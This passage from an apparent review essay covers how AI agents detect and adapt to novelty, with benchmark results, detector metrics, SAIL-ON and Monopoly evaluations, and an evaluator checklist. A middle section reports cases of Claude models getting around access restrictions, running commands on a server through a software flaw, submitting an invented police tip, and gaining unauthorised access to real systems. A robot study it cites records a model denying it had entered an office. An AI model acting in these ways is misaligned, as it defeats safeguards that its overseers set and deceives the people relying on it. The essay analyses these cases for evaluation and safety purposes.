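| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed what it was | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised changes equally often. Grok-4.20 then lost about 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, 8 more before it revised its strategy, and another 12 before it finished. In appraisal terms, it usually passed the novelty check but often failed to establish the cause. Across all the models, weak adapters retried failed approaches more often and gave up sooner. Strong adapters took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on ordinary ones, while weak adapters took less than one extra turn.

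The paper emphasises what happens after an agent recognises a change. That emphasis is right for Grok-4.20 but seems less apt for GPT-5.5, which lost only 6 points after recognising a change. GPT-5.5 never recognised a change in 19% of attempts, and those attempts account for most of its failures. If this pattern holds for newer models, better detection would help them more than better diagnosis. However, the judge was rating its own model's reasoning when it assessed GPT-5.5, and may have credited that reasoning more readily than Grok's.

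### Training agents on changed environments

The researchers then tried to train adaptation into a small model, Qwen3-8B. They mostly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, and also tried a second method, ECHO. All the training sets were the same size. The figures are success rates on Endless Terminals tasks that weren't in the training data.

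| Training | Ordinary tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO on ordinary and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with a stated intent for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

In the last row, the agent had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding these labels to the already trained model gave a success rate of 32.6% on changed tasks, and training with them gave 37.9%. Two extra rewards for sensible sequences of labels raised the rate only slightly, to 38.0% and 38.8%, and a third, meant to encourage exploration after a diagnosis, reduced it to 25.1%.

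Training on changed tasks clearly helped, since GRPO without them reached only 11.1%. But ECHO reached 26.3% when trained only on ordinary tasks, so better general training may provide part of the benefit. Singh and colleagues stress that the performance gap between ordinary and changed tasks was larger with ECHO than with no training. This is a poor reason to rate ECHO lower, because an agent that fails every task would show no gap either.

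On TB-Lite, which the training didn't cover, success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%, which is still too low to call the trained model adaptable. The tests are also limited to fairly short tasks with only one change at a time.

Engländer and colleagues had less success with three ways of fine-tuning agents to use unexpected information: selecting examples whose first moves were curious, removing and restoring files partway through a task, and inserting disruptive steps that the agent had to recover from. None of them made agents interact more with the planted solutions. One possible reason is that these agents learned by imitating sample runs, whereas an AGNI agent that ignored a change usually failed and got no reward. An agent can also succeed without opening a planted solution. The models and measures differ too much between the two studies to be sure.

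### Whether such agents are curious

Some researchers think that "curiosity" is the wrong word for anything these agents do. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, point out that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works. What changes is the text it reads and the way a program samples from its output. In their view, an agent that generates many varied ideas and tries them in arbitrary order is exploring at random. They would reserve the word for an agent that does the following:

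- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions with what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of the text it can read.
- In open-ended work, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

A curious agent studying a new material would consider several rival explanations, predict what each possible experiment would show if each were true, and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them. The drone did much the same when it tested two repairs to its climb model at different power settings.

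Researchers in reinforcement learning first rewarded agents for surprise. This led to the noisy TV problem, in which an agent in front of a screen of random static keeps being surprised and never leaves. Later researchers rewarded agents for improving their predictions instead, which is impossible with random static.

Fixed weights can't be the whole reason that agents ignore what they find, because GPT-5.5, whose weights were also fixed, revised its strategy in 77.5% of its attempts at changed tasks. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model can do some of the required updating internally as it reads. When a system's workings are hidden, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it.

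The fourth item on the list is probably the most practical for a designer. An agent that discovers on Monday that a folder has become read-only will have to rediscover it on Tuesday unless it keeps a record. The paper doesn't specify where to store such knowledge, so a file of notes that the agent reads before each task might be enough here.

### The same situation in words and through a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how models behave when they read about a situation and when they have to act in it. Five Claude models received six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. Everything the agent needed to know in these experiments arrived as text.

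The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they behaved much worse in the simulations, where they often failed to understand what was around them. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in the real world. The rates are better read as a comparison between the same situations in words and in a simulation. The study covered only Claude models. It names Fable 5.1 as one of the latest, so it probably leaves out Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

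The two examples seem to be different kinds of mistake. A model given a written scenario already has the relevant facts, while a robot has to establish them itself. In Smith and Lazarus's terms, the mistake about the knife looks like a failure of knowledge, and a model that had understood the scene would presumably have judged it correctly. The denial can't be explained that way, because a model that knows or suspects it was in the office has enough information to answer honestly. Better perception might prevent mistakes like the one about the knife, but not ones like the denial.

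The comparison also adds to the doubt about using language models to monitor hazards for robots, because Sinha and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on written descriptions of scenes.

### Obstacles that someone put there on purpose

Some obstacles are there for a reason, like the barrier across the drone's landing pad. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier that fall into four groups:

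- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one of the forms was a police tip that Claude had invented. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, which is several versions old. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for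 its internal evaluations.

In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction, treating a limit that someone had set on purpose as if it were a technical fault. The error with the forms was different because no restriction blocked the agent. It apparently misjudged the consequences of submitting them to real people. These are individual cases, so they give little indication of how often agents make these errors.

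Training agents to adapt is difficult because the right response to an obstacle can depend on why it is there. Singh and colleagues give a read-only folder as an example of a broken assumption, and their example of a good adaptation is to restore write access and finish the task. That is sensible if the folder became read-only by accident. If an administrator locked it to protect the files inside, the same action defeats a safeguard. The agent may get the same error message in both cases.

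| Obstacle | Reasonable response if it is a fault | Reasonable response if someone intended it |
|---|---|---|
| A folder is read-only | Restore write access | Save the work elsewhere, or ask |
| A website rejects the agent's access token | Renew the token through the normal login | Report that the data is off limits |
| The fetch tool refuses an address | Try again, or report a bug | Leave the page alone |

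AGNI's environments are solvable by design, and the reward depends on finishing the task, so an agent trained only on them has no chance to learn that some obstacles should be left alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task may involve violating constraints, and they suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries. Those environments would also be worth adding to the training data, with a reward for stopping and reporting. Until then, the safer default is for an agent to treat any access limit as intentional unless it has evidence of a fault or permission from someone entitled to give it. An agent that does this will ask some unnecessary questions.

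An agent's interest in finishing a task can also distort how it interprets evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that they were on the real internet, in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic simulated the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning.

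In one check, Anthropic researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding history. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but the accumulated context of the task had hindered it.

This suggests a simple substitute for the missing detector: a second copy of the model, which isn't working on the task, could read surprising outputs and state what they probably mean. Engländer and colleagues' prompt to reflect at the moment of discovery had a similar aim and raised interaction by 16 points. But they knew when to prompt, whereas a designer would need a rule for when to call the second copy or would have to run it at every step. The second copy should also see the raw output without the agent's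 reasoning, because Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated.

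## Testing detection and appraisal

An evaluator should first test the detector by itself, then measure how well the agent performs after something changes, and finally check whether the agent makes the right decisions. If a drone lands on burning debris, an evaluator can't tell from the landing alone whether the drone missed the fire or recognised it and underestimated the danger. This order also saves effort, because a common testing mistake can make a nearly useless detector look like one of the best.

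### Four measures of detection

Suppose a detector gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 to four moments of an ordinary flight. On another flight a fault begins, and the next four scores are 4, 5, 8 and 7. Evaluators commonly calculate four measures from scores like these:

- AUROC is the full name of the AUC. The anomalous moment scores higher than the ordinary one in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.
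- AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of alarms that are real, against the share of anomalous moments detected. As the threshold drops to catch each further anomalous moment, precision is 100%, 100%, 75% and 80%, which averages 0.89.
- The false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate is the share of ordinary moments that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch, say, 95% of anomalous ones. Here it has to catch all four, so the threshold is 4. One of the four ordinary moments scores higher, so the rate is 25%.
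- Detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm. With an alarm threshold of 6.5, the score of 8 triggers the alarm two steps after the fault begins.

Of these measures, only AUPRC depends on how common anomalies are. If the test had 40 ordinary moments with scores in the same proportions, the AUROC and the false-positive rate would stay the same, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.63 because ten ordinary moments would score 6. AUPRC figures are therefore not comparable between tests with different shares of anomalies.

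Detection delays are also hard to compare. Mittag and colleagues count from the moment a fault begins, while Zollicoffer and colleagues count from the first step at which the agent could observe the change. The second definition is fairer when a lock changes long before the agent tries its key. If a detector never raises an alarm, Mittag and colleagues record the remaining length of the episode as the delay, so a long average delay can mean that alarms were late or that there were none. A short delay alone is weak evidence of a good detector, because constant alarms also produce short delays. For one fault in Mittag and colleagues' tests, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

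### Nine faults in a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 to test detectors on whole episodes of an agent's behaviour. They trained one agent to land a simulated spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes. They tested the detectors on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins a third of the way through.

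Seven of the detectors use signals such as Mahalanobis distance, rolling statistics and the prediction error of an ensemble dynamics model. The eighth, Lyapunov divergence, finds a stretch of nominal flight similar to the one being tested and measures how quickly the two diverge.

The researchers added five of the faults to recordings and applied the other four during the flight. An engine that ignores commands changes where the lander goes and what the agent does next, so adding that fault to a recording would not be convincing.

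| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Rolling statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| All readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Every movement exaggerated | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% |
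| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Exaggeration that grows over 200 steps | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movement exaggerated only when the agent fires the main engine | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect unless they were only late. In the table, exaggerated movement and a sticking command have nearly equal AUROCs, but the sticking command has three times as many false positives, so one measure isn't enough.

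The last fault should have suited the ensemble dynamics model, because that model receives the agent's command as input. It had the best AUROC but raised no alarm before the end of any episode. Kernel density did best on the sticking command, even though it has no information about commands. The lander soon drifted into unusual positions, so the detector was responding to the consequences of the fault. A drone's designer might want a warning before those consequences appear.

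These rankings come from one trained agent in one simulated task, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark.

### Comparing with a clean twin

Novelty scores often rise towards the end of an ordinary episode. In a flight, for example, landing is harder to predict than cruising. Suppose a detector's scores alternate between 1 and 2 early in every flight and between 5 and 6 later, and a fault begins halfway through one flight without affecting them. If the evaluator compares that flight's scores after the fault began with those before it, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although the detector didn't respond to the fault.

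Matched-time comparison removes this error. The evaluator runs a clean twin, an episode with the same random seed but no fault, and compares scores from the same moments in both. In the example, both flights score 5, 6, 5, 6 in the second half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In OOD-RL-Bench, this change reduced the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.90 to 0.54, while that of the ensemble dynamics model fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Mittag and colleagues also labelled the later part of clean episodes as faulty, and Lyapunov divergence distinguished it from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.81. An evaluator can run this check before creating any faults. The check would also help to explain results such as DEEDEE's on Pusher, where the disturbances always came later in the episode.

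A drone in service has no clean twin, however, so its alarm threshold still has to allow for rising scores.

### A hypothesis that failed its control

In a later study, Mittag and colleagues tested a new detector called ACTI. They hoped to separate faults from movements that are merely hard to predict by training a second model to work backwards, from the next state and the action to the previous state. ACTI subtracts one log-likelihood from the other:

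$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

Here $q_f$ is the forward model's probability density for what happened and $q_r$ is the reverse model's. If turbulent air makes both predictions equally hard, the difficulty should cancel out, leaving a signal that responds mainly to faults. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ is from its usual value at that point in an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

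The researchers compared 15 detectors in six environments: the lunar lander, a swinging two-part arm, three simulated walking or running robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the ensemble dynamics model. It was also about 127 times faster at scoring. Its lead was largest for the weakest faults, where the AUROCs were 0.923 and 0.827.

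Mittag and colleagues then removed the reverse model and left everything else unchanged. The AUROC didn't differ significantly. The simpler version had a slightly better AUPRC and raised alarms roughly two steps sooner, so comparing forward and reverse predictions added no measurable benefit. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and adjusting for the point in the episode raised it by 0.009. They recommend the version without the reverse model.

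Without this control, the researchers would have credited the wrong idea. A control should match the new detector in everything except the part that is supposed to explain its success. Competing detectors should get the same treatment. The benefit of averaging was about as large as ACTI's lead over the ensemble dynamics model. That model's usual score comes from a single step, so averaging it as well might close much of the gap.

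The study illustrates two more ways to inflate a result. In a pilot with one policy and no clean twins, knowledge of the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but in the full study the gain was only 0.010. Researchers can also favour a detector by choosing fault severities after seeing its scores. Mittag and colleagues avoided this by setting the severities according to how much each fault changed the recordings.

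The selection rules excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, and only four faults qualified in all six environments. ACTI's score of 0.958 covers just those four, three of which had been almost perfectly detectable on the lunar lander. Late readings qualified in two environments, where ACTI's AUROC for them was only about 0.68.

### How SAIL-ON scored whole agents

An agent that detects novelty well may still fail to cope with it, so SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme that ran from 2019 to 2023, scored both detection and performance. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that evaluated them, so that the builders couldn't prepare for particular novelties.

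In each trial, an agent performed a series of ordinary tasks, such as games. At an unannounced point the evaluators introduced a novelty, which then persisted. A baseline agent with no means of handling novelty faced the same series.

Evaluators counted a trial as a correct detection only if the agent reported novelty after the change and never before it. They also recorded the share of trials with a premature report and the number of tasks that passed before a correct report. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, shows why ordinary accuracy isn't enough. Two agents facing the same novelty in Angry Birds both had an accuracy of 93%, but one detected it correctly in every trial, while the other reported it too early in 16% of them. The difference didn't show up in accuracy because each trial had only 10 to 20 ordinary levels and 100 novel ones.

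This strict rule suits an agent that changes its strategy permanently after one report. It is too strict for a drone that can check and dismiss an alarm, because the number of false alarms then matters more than whether any occurred.

Two formulas measure performance after the change:

$$\text{NRP}=\frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}},\qquad \text{PTI}=\frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}}+P_{\text{baseline, after}}}$$

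NRP stands for novelty reaction performance and PTI for performance task improvement. Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before a novelty and 20% after it, while the agent wins 45% after it. The PTI is 0.69, where 0.5 would be a tie, so the agent did much better than the baseline under the same conditions. The NRP is 0.75, which could reflect the agent's failure to recover or a novelty that made the game harder for everyone.

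DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* also lists two test conditions, "System Detection" and "Given Detection". Telling an agent that something has changed removes one possible reason for failure, which is that the agent did not detect the change. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling language-model agents about changes.

Holder and colleagues report that performance after novelty didn't depend directly on accurate detection, partly because some agents' methods were unaffected by the change. Agents that could describe a novelty didn't adapt significantly better either. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) also reports that better detection didn't always come with more wins in the board game Monopoly. On one group of hard novelties, the paper's agent detected 48%, twice as many as its best competitor, but won 29% of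 games to the competitor's 43%. On another group, it detected 32% but won 82% of games, more than the 76% it won with no novelty.

### Monopoly with hidden rule changes

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger Monopoly evaluation. Its agent compares the expected state of the board with the actual one and updates its rules when they differ. An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 hidden novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The novelties included new actions, such as choosing to stay in jail, new interactions, such as loans between players, and new relations between properties.

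The agent made no false reports and detected every novelty except 20% of the hard ones involving relations. The agent could detect some of those only by taking a particular action. For example, one rule required players to develop all the properties in a colour group evenly, and an agent that never owned the expensive green group could not discover it. Such a miss may have done the agent no harm, so a low detection rate isn't necessarily a sign of danger.

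A high score after novelty doesn't necessarily show adaptation either. With the hard relation novelties, the agent's win rate was 145% of the baseline's standard rate of 65%. But it had been 150% of that rate before the novelty, so the agent was a strong player throughout. Evaluators should always report scores from both before and after the novelty.

Thai and colleagues' own tests give better evidence of adaptation, because they ran the same planner with and without the novelty handler.

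| Kind of novelty | Wins with the handler | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83% | 76% |
| Relations | 82% | 68% |
| Interactions | 90% | 73% |

### Half credit for turning back

Win rate is a poor measure of judgement when the right response is to stop. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) propose a scoring system that accounts for this. In their simulated mission, an AI-controlled fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The novelty might be an increase in the missiles' range.

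The agent scores 1 if it destroys the store within the time limit and without friendly losses. It scores 0.5 if it turns back safely in time, and 0 if it loses an aircraft or runs out of time. An agent that recognises an impossible mission and turns back therefore scores higher than one that keeps sending aircraft and loses them.

The evaluators infer the agent's reasons from the outcome. They treat a score of 0.5 as evidence that the agent detected the novelty accurately and understood it well enough to justify turning back. An agent that aborts every mission would get the same score without detecting anything. Adding ordinary missions, where turning back is a mistake, would distinguish the two agents.

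The value of an abort also needs justification. An attack with probability $p$ of success has an expected score of $p$, so this system favours attacking whenever the chance of success exceeds 50%. A delivery drone needs far more caution. If a needless stop costs 20 and an accident costs 2,000, as before, then on a scale from 0 for an accident to 1 for a normal landing, a safe stop would score $1-20/2000=0.99$.

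### Testing appraisal separately

A test of appraisal needs cases where unfamiliarity and danger don't coincide. The table shows what happens when a drone with a perfect novelty detector diverts at every alarm and otherwise lands.

| Situation | Right decision | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pad in calm air | Land | Lands |
| Burning debris on the pad | Divert | Diverts |
| New poster beside the pad | Land | Diverts |
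| Strong, familiar gust near the railing | Climb and wait | Lands |

This drone would get full marks on a test with only the first two situations, but half marks on a test with all four. The test should also include novelties that call for different responses, such as a van that will leave in a minute and a fire that will last longer. Some novelties should be helpful, such as a second, closer pad. Pinto and colleagues call these bonus novelties, and an agent that treats everything new as a threat will miss the chance to use them.

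An evaluator can use pairs of cases to test whether the agent takes its goals and options into account. For example, the evaluator can show the drone the same burning debris when its battery is half full and when it is nearly empty, or put the same fire on the pad and then on a roof across the street. The right decision changes within each pair, although the novelty score may hardly change.

The evaluator should count mistakes and also score decisions by their consequences. With the penalties above, landing on burning debris is a hundred times worse than diverting needlessly, though both are mistakes.

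An evaluator can find the source of a mistake by repeating the case and giving the drone more information each time. If the drone decides correctly once it receives an alarm, the mistake came from the detector. If it still fails, the evaluator can add an accurate description of the fire. If the drone still lands, it has either misjudged what the fire means for its goal or has no suitable response.

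Developers shouldn't know which families of novelty, such as motor faults, will be in the final test. Mittag and colleagues recommend hiding them because later researchers can tune their detectors to a published set of faults. Hiding only the severity of a fault is too weak, because a detector tuned on motors that lose 10% of their power is already well prepared for motors that lose 20%. However, Holder and colleagues note that secrecy makes results hard for reviewers to verify. Publishing each hidden family after its last use would help, although evaluators would then need a new one.

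Published evaluations cover parts of this programme. Mittag and colleagues score alarms but not decisions. Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models could separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, but every scenario contained something unusual, so there were no familiar dangers. SAIL-ON hid its novelties and measured performance without scoring appraisal separately. Pinto and colleagues left testing whether an agent understands a novelty's impact to future work. Chadwick and colleagues score the decision to turn back but do not focus on harmless or helpful novelties. Singh and colleagues created changed tasks that were always solvable, so giving up was never the right answer.

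### A checklist for evaluators

1. Run the detector on clean episodes and check that it doesn't "detect" imaginary faults.
2. Choose faults and severities before seeing any detector's scores, and use several independently trained agents.
3. Compare each faulty episode with a clean twin.
4. Report AUROC, false positives at a fixed detection rate, delay, and the share of faults that never trigger an alarm.
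5. Remove the part of the detector that is supposed to explain its success, and test again.
6. Measure the agent's performance before and after novelty, alongside a baseline.
7. Add harmless novelties, helpful novelties and familiar dangers, and score each decision by its cost.
8. Repeat the failures with the alarm supplied, then with an accurate description as well.
9. Finish with families of novelty that the developers have never seen.
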